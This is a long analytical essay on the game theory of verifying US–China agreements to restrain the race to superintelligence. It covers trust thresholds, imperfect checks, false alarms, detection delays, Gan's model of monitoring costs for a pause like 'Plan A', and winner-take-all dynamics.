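If being left behind is a catastrophe, the threshold can be very high, as another example from Katzke and Futerman shows. Suppose the United States thinks that building superintelligence carries a 10 per cent risk of losing control, that holding back carries a 20 per cent risk that China will build it, and that both outcomes are equally disastrous. They say that a government concerned with survival would build. To prefer restraint, it would have to be at least 90 per cent confident that China would hold back too. The example leaves out war and a takeover at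 home. If those raised the total risk of disaster from racing to 50 per cent, the threshold would drop to 50 per cent. Imperfect verification is therefore enough only if these extra dangers are large or coming second is survivable.

Both sides also have to trust each other. *Mistrust, misperception, and misunderstanding* (Acemoglu and Wolitzky, 2024) derives the same threshold for conflicts in general, in different notation. In its model, some players always act aggressively. If A doubts B, A races out of fear, and B, expecting this, races too, even if B has no doubts about A. When both sides choose at the same time, mutual racing remains stable however much they trust each other. But if one side moves first and the other can observe its move, mutual racing is no longer stable when there is enough initial trust and misreadings are rare, because the first mover can show restraint and expect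 the other to follow.

### What a weak check adds

Suppose a government thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that its rival is complying. It runs a check that compliant states pass 95 per cent of the time and cheats pass 50 per cent of the time. Out of 100 such rivals, 19 of the 20 compliant states and 40 of the 80 cheats would pass. A pass therefore raises the government's estimate to 19 in 59, or about 32 per cent. That is enough for a government with a threshold of 25 per cent, but not for one with a threshold of 50 per cent.

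The table uses the same arithmetic to show how good a single check would have to be for other payoffs. It keeps the starting trust at 20 per cent and still assumes that honest states pass 95 per cent of the time. Its last row is the example of the 10 per cent risk of losing control, with survival counted as 1 and disaster as 0.

| Payoffs (a, b, c, d) | Trust needed | Share of cheats the check must catch |
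|---|---|---|
| 10, 2, 1, 0 | 11% | None, since 20% is already enough |
| 10, 4, 3, 1 | 25% | 29% |
| 10, 8, 3, 1 | 50% | 76% |
| 1, 0.9, 0.9, 0 | 90% | 97% |

A check that catches 29 per cent of cheats is enough to change the decision of the government that needs 25 per cent trust, and improving the check further doesn't affect that decision. Simple tools that are ready when talks begin may therefore provide most of the benefit, and a precise tool that arrives five years later may add little. For the government that needs 90 per cent trust, most of the benefit comes from making the checks more precise.

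Repeating a weak check would raise trust from 32 to 47 per cent on the second pass and to 63 per cent on the third, but only if each pass has an independent chance of catching a cheat. A state with a secret data centre will pass every inspection of its declared sites. Several crude checks of different kinds, such as satellite searches, staff interviews and power readings, are therefore likely to add more than repeating one check.

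Nuclear history offers some support for starting with an incomplete verification system. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, found that the strongest nuclear verification systems all followed weaker ones, and he recommends an early system for AI whose gaps states could close quickly once they had the political will. But he warns that when trust is low, weak monitoring gives each state a reason to break the agreement before the other does. If the government in the example had started at 5 per cent trust, a pass would have raised its trust to only 9 per cent, below every threshold in the table.

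A rival's willingness to accept a check can also be evidence that it is trustworthy. In *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation*, Kydd (2000) showed that states can reassure each other with costly signals if trustworthy states are more willing than untrustworthy ones to take risks to cooperate. Letting foreign inspectors into a data centre could be such a risk, so the invitation might build trust even if the inspectors' instruments are mediocre. Satellite monitoring can't provide this reassurance because it doesn't require the rival's permission.

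### How fast must the news travel?

Fudenberg and Koh reach a similar conclusion about how quickly each side must learn that the other has stopped. In their model, two developers keep advancing until each decides to stop for good, and the risk of a disaster that ruins both depends on the leader's progress. When one stops, the other finds out only after a random delay, during which the one that stopped falls behind and remains exposed to the risk. If the delay is too long, racing forever can be stable, although outcomes in which both stop may still exist.

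Detection can be slow and still rule out an endless race. In one illustration, where racing would bring disaster after a year on average, an average detection delay of up to 15 years is short enough. Survival is worth so much more than a brief lead that even a small chance that the rival will stop too justifies stopping. If the technology were twice as dangerous, the limit would rise to 35 years. Once detection is fast enough, the remaining excess racing shrinks roughly in proportion to the delay, so halving a delay of one year reduces racing far more than halving a delay of one week.

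Fudenberg and Koh then let each developer suspect that the other is a type that never stops. In the same illustration, if each puts the chance that the other is rational below about 5 per cent, no speed of detection prevents the race. At about 8 per cent, a modest improvement in monitoring can do harm. If the average delay in detection is above about 28 months, the two could agree to stop on the same day. Between about 28 and 7 months, each would rather keep going until it sees that the other has stopped. Below about 7 months, stopping first becomes worthwhile. Faster detection does harm in this way only in a narrow band of trust, roughly 7 to 12 per cent.

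### False alarms

If both sides prefer restraint, many of the violations a monitor reports will be errors. In the example above, honest states fail 5 per cent of checks. With one check a month, an honest state has a 46 per cent chance of failing at least once in a year. If two honest states are both checked monthly, the chance that at least one of them fails a check that year is 71 per cent.

One failed check can be enough to end the agreement. A government that trusted its rival at 80 per cent would drop to 29 per cent after a failure. If it needed 50 per cent to keep to the agreement, it would go back to racing, even if the rival had done nothing wrong. If the check caught 95 per cent of cheats with the same rate of false alarms, trust would fall further, to 17 per cent, because a failure would be stronger evidence of cheating. Once a check is good enough to get an agreement started, reducing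 false alarms may be a better use of research money than catching more cheats. If honest states failed only 1 per cent of checks, an honest state's chance of at least one failure during the year would be 11 per cent.

Who sees the error also matters. Acemoglu and Wolitzky studied a repeated game in which two sides take turns to move first, and each sometimes mistakes a peaceful move for a hostile one. If both sides can see the misreading, two peaceful players eventually settle into cooperation. If only the side that misread the move sees the false signal, one early mistake can trap them in conflict permanently. For example, B wrongly thinks A has raced and races in response. A doesn't know about the misreading, so it takes B's response as proof of bad faith and races too.

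Making errors rarer doesn't necessarily prevent the conflict they cause. In a version of the game where each side remembers only the other's latest opening move, the share of time spent in conflict never falls to zero, however rare mistakes become, because a rarer mistake looks more like deliberate hostility and recovery takes longer. The players in these games care only about the current round, whereas real governments can plan ahead and talk to each other. Still, the result is a reason to use instruments whose readings both sides receive, and to agree on a procedure for investigating failed checks. A secret intelligence report is a poor basis for an accusation because the accused state can't see the evidence and so can't correct it.

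### Do governments see the danger?

The formula uses the payoffs that leaders believe they face. If a government is confident that it can control superintelligence and win without a war, it will prefer racing alone to mutual restraint, and no proof of its rival's compliance will persuade it to stop.

Katzke and Futerman reply that the case for racing already assumes well-informed governments. A government would have reason to race for superintelligence only if it grasped what superintelligence could do, and then it should also see why rivals would attack to prevent it. The reply is convincing about war, since that danger follows directly from the military advantage the racers expect. It is weaker on loss of control, because a leader can expect superintelligence to be a powerful weapon and still believe that his own engineers will keep it in check. Katzke and Futerman themselves say that the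 task now is to establish a shared understanding of the dangers.

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models how much danger leaders would have to perceive, assuming that racing carries a 15 per cent risk of catastrophe. For two equally capable states, a winner-take-all prize and little technological uncertainty, its formulas produce a trust dilemma only if leaders think losing control would be between about 1.6 and 8.9 times as bad as winning would be good. Below that range both states race, while above it each holds back even if the other races, so neither needs verification to justify restraint. A state that is far behind would need a higher ratio, above about 4.2, to hold back against a restrained rival.

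Roussel and colleagues think governments increasingly perceive the danger, and cite open letters, opinion polls, the 2023 Bletchley Declaration and the new national AI safety institutes. Most of this evidence dates from 2023 and 2024, and a state can sign a declaration without giving anything up. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* says Xi Jinping has mentioned the risk of losing control of AI, but that outsiders can't easily tell what he meant. States' perception of the danger also affects how much checking they will tolerate. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) says states accepted burdensome nuclear inspections because they strongly believed in the danger of nuclear war, and that their belief in AI risk could be stronger or weaker.

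One government may also be wrong about whether the other is racing. According to *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026), only Washington so far appears to be promoting the idea of a race to superintelligence. If that is right, and if American leaders would hold back once they knew it, even crude evidence about China's largest projects could be valuable.

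## What does verification change if each side is tempted to cheat?

In a prisoner's dilemma, proof that a rival is holding back gives a government no reason to hold back too. Verification can still change the outcome if it reveals cheating early enough for the other side to start racing again. The cheater then faces an ordinary race instead of the unopposed lead it hoped for, so if early detection is likely enough, neither side gains by cheating.

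### Detection in RAND's models

RAND, an American research organisation, has published two game-theoretic studies of the race to AGI, meaning AI that can do most economic and military thinking in place of people. In *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) model two countries that each choose between a baseline pace and an accelerated one that neglects safety. The country that gets AGI first receives A and the other receives a smaller amount, B. If only one accelerates, the slower country's chance of winning drops from one half to x. If either accelerates, both suffer a shared loss c from the added danger.

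A side that accelerates against a slow rival therefore gains (0.5 − x)(A − B) and loses c. The game is a prisoner's dilemma if the gain is larger than c and a trust dilemma if it is smaller. With prizes of 10 and 2 and an x of 25 per cent, the game changes from one to the other at c = 2.

If the countries play the prisoner's dilemma only once, no check would change either one's choice. Abraham and colleagues also model a repeated game, in which the countries collect smaller returns each round until AGI arrives. Each can then threaten to accelerate permanently if the other accelerates once. Suppose c is 1, and each round a country gets 1 if both go slowly, 0.5 if both accelerate, and 1.5 if it accelerates alone. The paper's formula implies that the threat works as long as the chance of AGI arriving in any one round is below 50 per cent. Above that, too few rounds are likely to remain for the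 punishment to deter cheating.

The threat of punishment assumes that each country sees the other's move after a single round. Abraham and colleagues acknowledge that punishment requires detection, but their equations have no term for how reliable or fast detection is, so the equations can't show how good verification tools need to be.

In *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, Root (2026) is more pessimistic about repeated play. In the simplest version of the game, the United States and China would both grow fastest by cooperating, but they end up sabotaging each other. Repeating the game, adding powerful new weapons, and allowing first strikes all make the rivalry worse. Cooperation becomes possible when Root adds dangers that build up over time and threaten both countries, such as misuse or loss of control.

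### Putting a price on detection

In *Agreements Have a Clock*, the economist Li Gan (2026) uses a model that includes the cost of monitoring to ask what an agreement such as "Plan A" would need in order to hold. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, presents Plan A in *AI 2040* as a recommendation, not a prediction. Under the plan, the United States and China would agree in 2029 not to race to superintelligence, pause in 2035 with AI at the level of top human experts, and restart in 2040. Inspectors would count chips, and training would take place only in audited data centres.

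In Gan's game, one country leads and the other is six months behind. During a pause, each can comply or secretly advance. Both have the same four payoffs.

| Payoff | What happens | Value |
|---|---|---|
| T | The country advances and its rival doesn't respond | 3.2 |
| C | Both pause | 2.5 |
| R | Both race | 1.0 |
| S | The country waits while its rival advances | 0.6 |

These values come from more basic assumptions. Survival is worth 1 to each side and full strategic control is worth another 4, with control split evenly if both sides advance or both pause. The risk of catastrophe is 10 per cent if both pause, 20 per cent if one advances and 40 per cent if both do. Advancing subtracts 0.8 from a side's payoff and pausing subtracts 0.2. If both pause, each side therefore gets 0.9 × (1 + 2) − 0.2 = 2.5, while a side that advances alone gets 0.8 × (1 + 4) − 0.8 = 3.2. Without monitoring, the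 game is a prisoner's dilemma.

The game then runs as follows:

1. The leader proposes a monitoring intensity, m. This is the rate at which monitoring would produce findings against a cheat, in findings per month.
2. If the follower refuses, both race and get R. If it accepts, each pays ηm in advance, where η (eta) is the cost of one unit of intensity.
3. Each country decides whether to pause or secretly advance.
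4. If one advances, the other can respond only if a finding arrives within the response window, w. It then restarts its own programme and both get R. If no finding arrives in time, the cheat gets T and its rival gets S.

The threat of restarting the race deters cheating only if the victim would do better by restarting than by waiting. That condition holds here, because a race is worth 1.0 to the victim and waiting is worth 0.6.

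Findings arrive at random, so the chance that none arrives within the window is e^(−mw), where e is about 2.718. A cheat can expect T × e^(−mw) + R × (1 − e^(−mw)), and a country that complies gets C. Complying is at least as good when

e^(−mw) ≤ (C − R) / (T − R).

Taking logarithms gives the minimum monitoring that deters cheating:

m ≥ ξ/w, where ξ = ln((T − R) / (C − R)).

The quantity ξ (xi) measures the temptation to cheat. In the example it is ln(2.2/1.5), or 0.383. If the window halves, the countries need twice as much monitoring.

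They also have to be willing to pay for it. A country signs only if C − ηm is at least R, which sets a maximum:

m ≤ (C − R) / η.

Gan sets η at 27, so the maximum is 1.5/27, or 0.0556 findings a month. An agreement is possible only if the minimum for deterrence doesn't exceed this maximum, which requires a window of at least 0.383/0.0556, or 6.89 months. With a shorter window, the burden of enough monitoring to deter cheating would exceed the value of cooperation.

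### Why a 32 per cent chance of detection is enough

The window is 12 months at the start of the pause, so to deter cheating, monitors must detect it at a rate of 0.0319 a month. At that rate, cheating would go undetected for 31 months on average, and the monitors would have only a 32 per cent chance of finding it within the 12 months.

A 32 per cent chance of detection is enough to remove the incentive to cheat, because a side that cheats has more to lose than to gain. Succeeding would raise its payoff from 2.5 to 3.2, a gain of 0.7, while being caught would lower it to 1.0, a loss of 1.5. With a 68 per cent chance of success, the average payoff from cheating is 0.68 × 3.2 + 0.32 × 1.0 = 2.5, the same as for complying.

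The threshold is an old result. Game theorists have studied arms control inspections since the early 1960s, when the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency commissioned the first serious work. In Avenhaus (2004), *Applications of Inspection Games*, a state that gains d from an undetected violation and loses b from a detected one complies if its chance of escaping detection is below 1/(1 + d/b). With Gan's values of 0.7 for d and 1.5 for b, the threshold is 68 per cent. Earlier work also included time limits on detection. Canty, Rothenstein and Avenhaus (2001), *A sequential attribute sampling inspection game for item facilities*, used a "critical time to detection" for inspections of storage sites. Gan adds a link between the time limit and the growth of computing power, so the limit changes during the agreement.

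Monitoring that deters a calculating government gives little protection against one that cheats anyway. A leader who misjudged the odds, or who valued control more than the model assumes, would still succeed 68 per cent of the time. Cutting that to 10 per cent would require monitoring that produces 0.19 findings a month, more than three times the rate either country would pay for.

At the minimum level of monitoring, complying is as good as cheating only if a country is certain its rival will comply. If it has any doubt, racing is better. Gan notes that mutual racing remains an equilibrium even after both countries accept monitoring. Monitoring above the minimum in effect turns the prisoner's dilemma into a trust dilemma, so the earlier formula for how much trust a government needs also applies here. The table shows the results for Gan's payoffs and the 12-month window.

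| Findings per month | Cost to each country | Chance that a breakout succeeds | Trust needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0319 | 0.86 | 68% | 100% |
| 0.0400 | 1.08 | 62% | 64% |
| 0.0556 | 1.50 | 51% | 36% |

Monitoring a quarter more than the minimum greatly reduces the trust each side needs. The monitoring in the bottom row costs the whole gain from cooperation, so at Gan's price neither country would benefit from signing. At half that price, it would cost 0.75 and leave each country clearly better off than in a race.

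Cheaper monitoring helps in this way only if governments use the savings to buy more of it. In Gan's solution they buy the minimum, so halving the price halves their bill and a breakout is as likely to succeed as before. Wittman (1989), in *Arms Control Verification and Other Games Involving Imperfect Detection*, similarly found that states use verification technology less often when it is better. Avenhaus's example of ticket inspections in Munich shows how this can happen. If a fare is €2 and the fine is €60, checking one passenger in 30 is enough to make fare-dodging pointless. If inspectors missed half the dodgers they checked, they would have to check one in 15.

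### Why the window shrinks

The follower's window is the time it would take to catch up with the paused leader. Gan's follower progresses through its own research and through diffusion, which is ideas spreading from the leader. Diffusion closes 10.6 per cent of the remaining gap each month and at first provides 81 per cent of the follower's progress. As the gap narrows, there is less to copy, so closing a six-month lag takes 12 months. Gan takes the lag and the catch-up time from the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, where they are judgements rather than measurements.

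During the pause, both countries stop improving their AI, so the leader appears to stay exactly as far ahead as before, but both keep installing chips. Gan assumes that compute doubles every six months and that research speed at a given level of AI doubles every year. A secret programme that starts later in the pause begins with more chips than one that starts earlier, but with equally capable AI. It would need 12 months to catch up if it started when the pause began, 8.6 months if it started a year later, and 5.7 months if it started two years later.

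The monitoring needed for deterrence therefore rises. At month 18 it is 0.0539 findings a month, just under the maximum the countries will pay for, and it reaches that maximum at month 18.9. At month 24 it is 0.0667. Monitoring at that level would still deter cheating, but each country would get 0.70, less than the 1.0 it gets from racing, so neither would pay for it. Gan's pause lasts 36 months, so cooperation ends about halfway through.

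### What cheaper and faster checks buy

Gan varied the cost of monitoring and several other assumptions.

| Assumption changed | Last month in which cooperation can hold |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never starts |
| Responding to a finding takes one month | 14.8 |
| Responding to a finding takes two months | 10.9 |
| Compute doubles every three months | 10.9 |
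| Both countries do matched, verified safety research | 25.5 |

If the cost is halved, cooperation can hold for as long as the game applies, which is until month 31.8. After that, the pause is due to end before a secret programme could catch up.

These results give a rough value for research that makes monitoring cheaper. An agreement can't start if η is above 47. Research that cut η from 54 to 27 would make an agreement possible, and that agreement would be worth 0.64 to each country at the outset, after paying for monitoring. Halving η again would save each country another 0.43 and extend the agreement by about a year. Research is therefore most valuable when monitoring is slightly too expensive for an agreement. Nobody knows whether real monitoring is cheap enough for one, and the model leaves out the cost of the research.

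Responding slowly to a finding also shortens cooperation, by about four months for the first month of delay. Verifiers who take several weeks to confirm an alarm use up time the victim needs, so research on quickly resolving disputed findings may be as useful as research on sensors. Cheaper monitoring can make up for some delay. With a two-month delay, halving the cost of monitoring extends cooperation from month 10.9 to month 25.4.

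Rivals with similar amounts of compute have less time to cooperate. Gan kept the six-month lag but made the follower rely more on its own research and less on diffusion. Cooperation ends at month 8 when diffusion's share of the follower's early progress falls from 81 to 61 per cent, and at month 2.5 when it falls to 41 per cent. A follower with as much compute as the leader would catch up in 4.4 months, and deterring it would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring as in the main example. At the baseline cost of monitoring, no agreement is possible. Halving that cost would allow one to start, but Gan's formula implies that it would last only about five months.

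The main example may therefore be too optimistic about China. In it, the follower's own research equals what 1.7 per cent of the leader's compute would produce, which seems low for a country with its own frontier laboratories.

Matched safety research extends cooperation by making it more valuable. If the follower does as much safety research as the leader, Gan estimates that the risk of catastrophe under mutual restraint falls by about a third. In the game, this raises C from 2.5 to 2.6 and lowers the shortest workable window to 5.44 months, without changing how fast the follower could catch up. The benefit disappears if verifying the safety work raises the unit cost of monitoring by more than 27 per cent. These checks might be expensive, because a verifier would have to recognise safety research, which is harder to define than a large training run.

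### How far do the results depend on the assumptions?

Gan chose the payoffs for illustration, and there is no evidence on which to base the values of survival and control. The dates also depend heavily on the risks assumed. In Gan's separate simulation of AI development, a full-speed race ends in catastrophe 80 per cent of the time, and a completed pause cuts this to 2.3 per cent. With those figures, a leader that discovered a breakout early in the pause would rather keep waiting than join such a dangerous race, so its threat to restart would not be credible and no amount of monitoring would deter the follower. After 6.1 months, safety research has reduced the danger of a race enough to make the threat credible, and cooperation can then hold until month 10.4. If a race carries only a 28 per cent risk, cooperation is worth less and ends almost immediately, or at month 5.3 if monitoring costs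 half as much.

The model also fixes the leader's own window at 12 months. If that window shrinks as compute grows, cooperation could end at month 12.4, depending on how large a lead would be decisive.

All findings in the game are true, which is a generous assumption. If there is a 10 per cent chance that a false alarm restarts the race between two honest countries, mutual restraint is worth 2.35 and the shortest workable window rises from 6.89 to about 9.8 months, so cooperation ends around month 8. If the chance is 20 per cent, the countries need a window of 13.6 months but have only 12 at the start, so no agreement is possible at the baseline cost.

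Avenhaus found that if false alarms are damaging, an inspector who expects a state to comply would rather not inspect, and the state can then cheat. Compliance becomes stable if the inspector always inspects and publicly commits to a particular false-alarm rate. Gan's countries make a similar commitment by paying for monitoring in advance. Clear-cut evidence may also be the wrong goal. O'Neill's *Why a Good Verification System Can Give Ambiguous Evidence* uses a simple model to show that a system can deter more violations and raise fewer false alarms while producing more ambiguous evidence. If a system deters nearly all cheating, an alarm may well be a mistake.

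The price of monitoring is the hardest assumption to interpret. At the start of the pause, each country pays 0.86 for monitoring, nearly as much as the value the model assigns to national survival, not counting strategic control. Real equipment should cost far less relative to such stakes, since Cankaya's target is less than a tenth of the price of the hardware being monitored. If so, governments could afford much more monitoring than those in Gan's model buy, and research that only saved money would add little.

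But the model also assumes that countries can buy as much detection as they like at a constant price. They can't do that today for a few thousand chips in an ordinary building, so research that made such sites detectable at all would be worth more than the model suggests. Gan counts only the resources that monitoring uses and leaves out the security risk of opening data centres to a rival, which could make the burden of monitoring much higher.

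### Does the clock apply to Plan A?

Gan's dates don't transfer directly to Plan A. The plan pauses AI at the level of top human experts, while Gan's example pauses it much earlier, when AI can automate machine learning engineering. The two also differ on the resources a cheater would have. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) reports an estimate that the two governments could find 98.5 per cent of existing chips and move them to audited sites. A secret project using the other 1.5 per cent would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. The blog's author, who wrote some of the plan's text and has recommended grants for building the monitoring technology, expects that technology to take one or two years.

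The windows in Gan's model are all much shorter than a decade, because the cheat can use its country's whole research programme. The AI Futures Project is mainly worried about hidden chips. New chips that go to audited sites don't help a hidden project, but new algorithms may. A reply in *Additional research for Plan A* gives this as the reason the plan expands compute and limits algorithmic progress.

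That choice makes the other kind of breakout more dangerous. A government could switch its own audited data centres to forbidden training, and the more chips it had installed, the faster it would advance. Inspectors there should notice this much sooner than they would notice a hidden building, but their government would also have less time to respond. Gan's model uses a single detection rate and a single window, so it can't represent both kinds of cheating at once. A commenter on the plan's announcement prefers restricting the chip supply and letting algorithms improve. In Gan's model, stopping the growth of compute would stop the window from shrinking, but better algorithms would help hidden projects.

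In *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, Friedman objects that monitoring can reveal a violation but can't give a state a reason to stay in the agreement as technology, leaders and relative power change. Friedman adds that, by the plan's own assessment, many of the essential systems don't exist yet. Gan's limit on what countries will pay addresses whether staying is worthwhile, but it assumes that payoffs never change.

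Cheaper monitoring can keep an agreement working despite some political changes. Suppose a new leader in the follower country values an unanswered breakout at 4.0 instead of 3.2. At the baseline monitoring cost, deterrence would then require a window of about 12.5 months, so the agreement would fail from the first day. At half that cost, it would require only 6.2 months, and cooperation could last until about month 22.

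## What is verification worth if the first to finish takes everything?

In a race where each side is tempted to cheat, verification works because a government that catches the other side breaking the agreement early can start racing again. In a winner-take-all race, that threat may not deter cheating. A leader who expects lasting control has no obvious reason to accept monitoring, and a follower who has already lost can't retaliate, however good its evidence.

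### The leader who won't sign

Daley (2026), the chief AI officer of Western University in Canada, makes the first half of this argument in *Proving the Negative*, although he favours limited monitoring between the United States and China. He grants that a large enough lead might bring a durable and decisive advantage. Monitoring would weaken that advantage by warning the rival, so the leader would refuse it and the side that expected to lose would welcome it. Some nuclear agreements worked partly because each side accepted parity and its own vulnerability, but a race for a lasting monopoly may offer no such basis for restraint.

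Hunter Ash, quoted in *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, thinks that AGI differs from nuclear weapons because building it and using it are the same act. A country can build nuclear weapons without using them, which leaves its rival time to build its own and threaten retaliation. In his view, if one side builds AGI in secret and keeps control of it, the other has lost before it can respond.

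The post replies that the harm of losing to the rival, which its formula leaves out, never turns a trust dilemma into a prisoner's dilemma. This is correct, but that harm still affects how sure a government must be of its rival's restraint before it holds back. Suppose the risk of losing control is 20 per cent, and losing control is nine times as bad as winning is good. Under the post's payoffs, the government must be 44 per cent sure if losing to the rival is as bad as winning is good, and 62 per cent sure if it is three times as bad. Ash's worry is therefore a reason to want better verification.

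The problem is harder when one side is far ahead. The post mentions in a footnote that a side that is likely to win and faces little risk can prefer mutual racing to mutual restraint, which is called deadlock. If losing control is again nine times as bad as winning is good, a side with an 80 per cent chance of winning is in deadlock whenever the risk is below about 6 per cent. No check on its rival would change its mind, because it would rather race even if it trusted that rival completely.

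Aarne and Petrie (2025) offer a simple model of the same choice in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*. An agreement is worth 1 to each side, winning the race is worth U, and losing or a catastrophe is worth 0. A side with a chance q of winning prefers the agreement if U × q × (1 − the risk of catastrophe) is below 1. The table shows how large that risk has to be for a side to prefer the agreement.

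| Value of winning (agreement = 1) | 50% chance of winning | 80% chance of winning |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | Any risk is enough | 17% |
| 2 | Any risk above zero | 38% |
| 5 | 60% | 75% |

Quick detection reduces the head start a government would gain by cheating, so verification can move that government from the right-hand column towards the left. If winning is worth 2, this changes the decision of any government that puts the risk below 38 per cent. If winning is worth 5, it matters only to a government that puts the risk between 60 and 75 per cent. Once winning is worth more than 2, the range of risk estimates in which verification can affect a government's choice narrows as the value of winning grows.

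A leader with an 80 per cent chance of winning an open race stays in the right-hand column however good the monitoring is. Aarne and Petrie suggest that the follower could offer concessions. If winning is worth 2 and the risk is 10 per cent, racing is worth 1.44 to this leader, so the concessions would have to make the agreement 44 per cent more valuable to it. The model treats defeat by a rival as equal to extinction, which Aarne and Petrie admit is unrealistic. States would probably prefer defeat, so racing is more tempting than it appears in the model.

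### When both sides might want a warning

A leader who doubts that its lead will last could still accept monitoring. For that case, Daley proposes a modest bargain in which each country declares any training run above a set size before it starts, monitors watch the run, and neither country has to stop developing AI. He thinks such an exchange of warnings is plausible if both sides expect development to continue, neither expects a small temporary lead to become a long monopoly, and the downsides of an emergency effort to catch up would outweigh the benefits of secrecy.

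These conditions concern beliefs that a leader can't easily test in advance, since nobody has built an AI that could bring lasting control. A leader who thinks it might lose its lead has some reason to want a bargain that would protect it if a rival unexpectedly overtook it. It would lose interest in the bargain if it grew more confident. Daley also assumes that such a bargain is available and doesn't try to show that it is.

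The warning also has to arrive during the training run. Daley points out that monitors provide information but no warning if they discover a forbidden run only after someone has trained and copied the model. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), a model of competing AI firms, a firm that secretly races gains a lead equal to the detection lag multiplied by the difference between full speed and the agreed pace. If the agreed pace is half of full speed and detection takes six months, the cheating firm ends up three months ahead and stays there, even if its rival then races too. Evaluators working inside the firms would shorten the lag and so make restraint possible in more cases, but joint racing remains an equilibrium however short the lag is.

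### Does seeing the rival make racing more dangerous?

If the race continues, knowing more about a rival can increase the danger. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between zero and some maximum, and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety level, so being more careful slows it down. The team with the highest score builds its AI first. That AI works with a probability equal to the team's safety level, and otherwise causes a disaster for everyone.

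The model also has a measure of enmity. At its highest value, 1, a rival's success is as bad for a team as a disaster, which fits a winner-take-all race. With two such teams and a maximum capability of 4, a team that knows only its own capability sets its safety at half its capability, up to the limit of 1. A strong team can be more cautious because it is probably ahead. If each team also knows the other's capability, the leader sets its safety equal to its lead, again up to 1. If the leader were any more cautious, the follower would gain by cutting its own safety to overtake.

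Suppose two teams have capabilities of 3.1 and 3.0. If they can't see each other's capabilities, both choose full safety. If they can, the leader cuts its safety to 0.1 and the chance of disaster is 90 per cent. With capabilities of 1.1 and 0.1, a leader who can't see its rival's capability accepts a 45 per cent risk, while one who can takes no risk. Averaged over all possible pairs, the chance of disaster is about 8 per cent when capabilities are private and 23 per cent when they are public. Public knowledge can be safer when enmity is low and capability matters less than risk-taking. For example, with an enmity of 0.5 and a maximum capability of 1, the chance of disaster is 42 per cent when capabilities are public and 56 per cent when they are private.

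In this model the team with the higher score always wins. *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) adds luck, with a measure called decisiveness. A team whose score is 0.1 higher wins 65 per cent of the time when decisiveness is 6, and 99 per cent of the time when it is 50. More decisive races are usually more dangerous, because a small cut in safety raises the chance of winning by more. In the paper's illustration, public knowledge is riskier when decisiveness is above 6, and private knowledge is riskier below it. As decisiveness falls and luck matters more, close rivals who can see each other quickly become more cautious, because cutting safety gains them little. Rivals who can't see each other change their behaviour more slowly.

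Emery-Xu and colleagues find examples of both effects in the Cold War. The launch of Sputnik in 1957 revealed a close race in space and led the United States to speed up a satellite programme it had neglected. In the missile race, secrecy was harmful because it left American officials believing the Soviet Union was far ahead. They built missiles quickly, then learned in 1961 that the United States had 40 and the Soviet Union had 4. But the United States had more than 1,000 by 1965, so most of the build-up came after it learned the truth, which weakens the example.

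Neither model lets the teams agree to stop, so the results don't show that verifying an agreement is dangerous. They do show that what a check reveals matters. A check that reveals only whether a training run exceeded the limit gives a rival much less reason to cut corners than one that reveals how close the two sides are in the race. That favours designs such as Cankaya's sealed room, which is meant to release only a verdict, over counting a rival's chips, which also reveals how strong the rival is.

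### How big a lead is decisive?

Gan's formula can test the claim that verification is worthless when the first to finish takes everything. In his main example, which has a leader and a follower, the formula requires a response window of at least 6.89 months. Gan also considers two equally capable countries and asks how far ahead a secret programme must get before its lead is decisive. He measures the lead in months of full-speed progress from the start of the pause. The last column below applies his formula if monitoring costs half as much.

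| Lead that decides the race | Last month of cooperation | With monitoring at half the cost |
|---|---|---|
| Any lead at all | Never starts | Never starts |
| 6 months | Never starts | 10.9 |
| 9 months | 5.7 | 19.6 |
| 12 months | 12.4 | 26.2 |

If any lead is decisive, the sceptics are right, and no amount of monitoring deters a breakout. If it takes a six-month lead to be decisive, cheaper monitoring makes possible an agreement that lasts most of a year, where otherwise there would be none. When rivals are evenly matched, the value of verification research therefore depends heavily on how quickly an advantage in AI becomes an advantage in power, which nobody has measured.

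It also matters what counts as winning. Gan's main example treats a follower's breakout as successful once it passes the paused leader. If the winner is instead the first country to reach AI better than human scientists in every field, the follower can't win by cheating in this way. The leader would restart on schedule and still finish first, in month 39.6, because the follower's own research is much slower. Only cheating by the leader would then be decisive. If the leader had to complete the whole 18-month course in secret, the formula would allow cooperation until month 22.8. It can therefore be easier to guard against cheating when only the first to finish wins than when being briefly ahead is enough.

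Unequal prospects make agreement harder. In the main example, each country expects half of the control if both race, and cooperation lasts until month 18.9. If the leader expects 55 per cent, cooperation ends at month 10.8, and at 60 per cent it ends at month 2.9. It ends earlier because the follower is more tempted to cheat, since it gains less from cooperating but a successful breakout would still give it everything.

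The leader in Gan's model is willing to sign because the agreement gives it the same share of control as a race would. If the agreement instead split control equally and the leader were certain to win a race, then under Gan's other assumptions the race would be worth 2.2 to the leader and the pause 2.5 before monitoring costs. The leader would still prefer the pause, because racing carries a 40 per cent risk of catastrophe and pausing 10 per cent. If control were worth 10 instead of 4, the race would be worth 5.8 and the pause 5.2, and the leader would refuse to sign.

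These results depend mostly on the shared danger created by racing, which Gan assumes is riskier than pausing. If the risk of catastrophe is instead 10 per cent whether neither country advances, one does or both do, mutual restraint is still worth 2.5. But the value of an unanswered breakout rises from 3.2 to 3.7, and that of a mutual race from 1.0 to 1.9. Cooperation then gains each country only 0.6, all of it from money not spent on racing. To deter cheating, monitors need a 67 per cent chance of catching it in time, up from 32 per cent.

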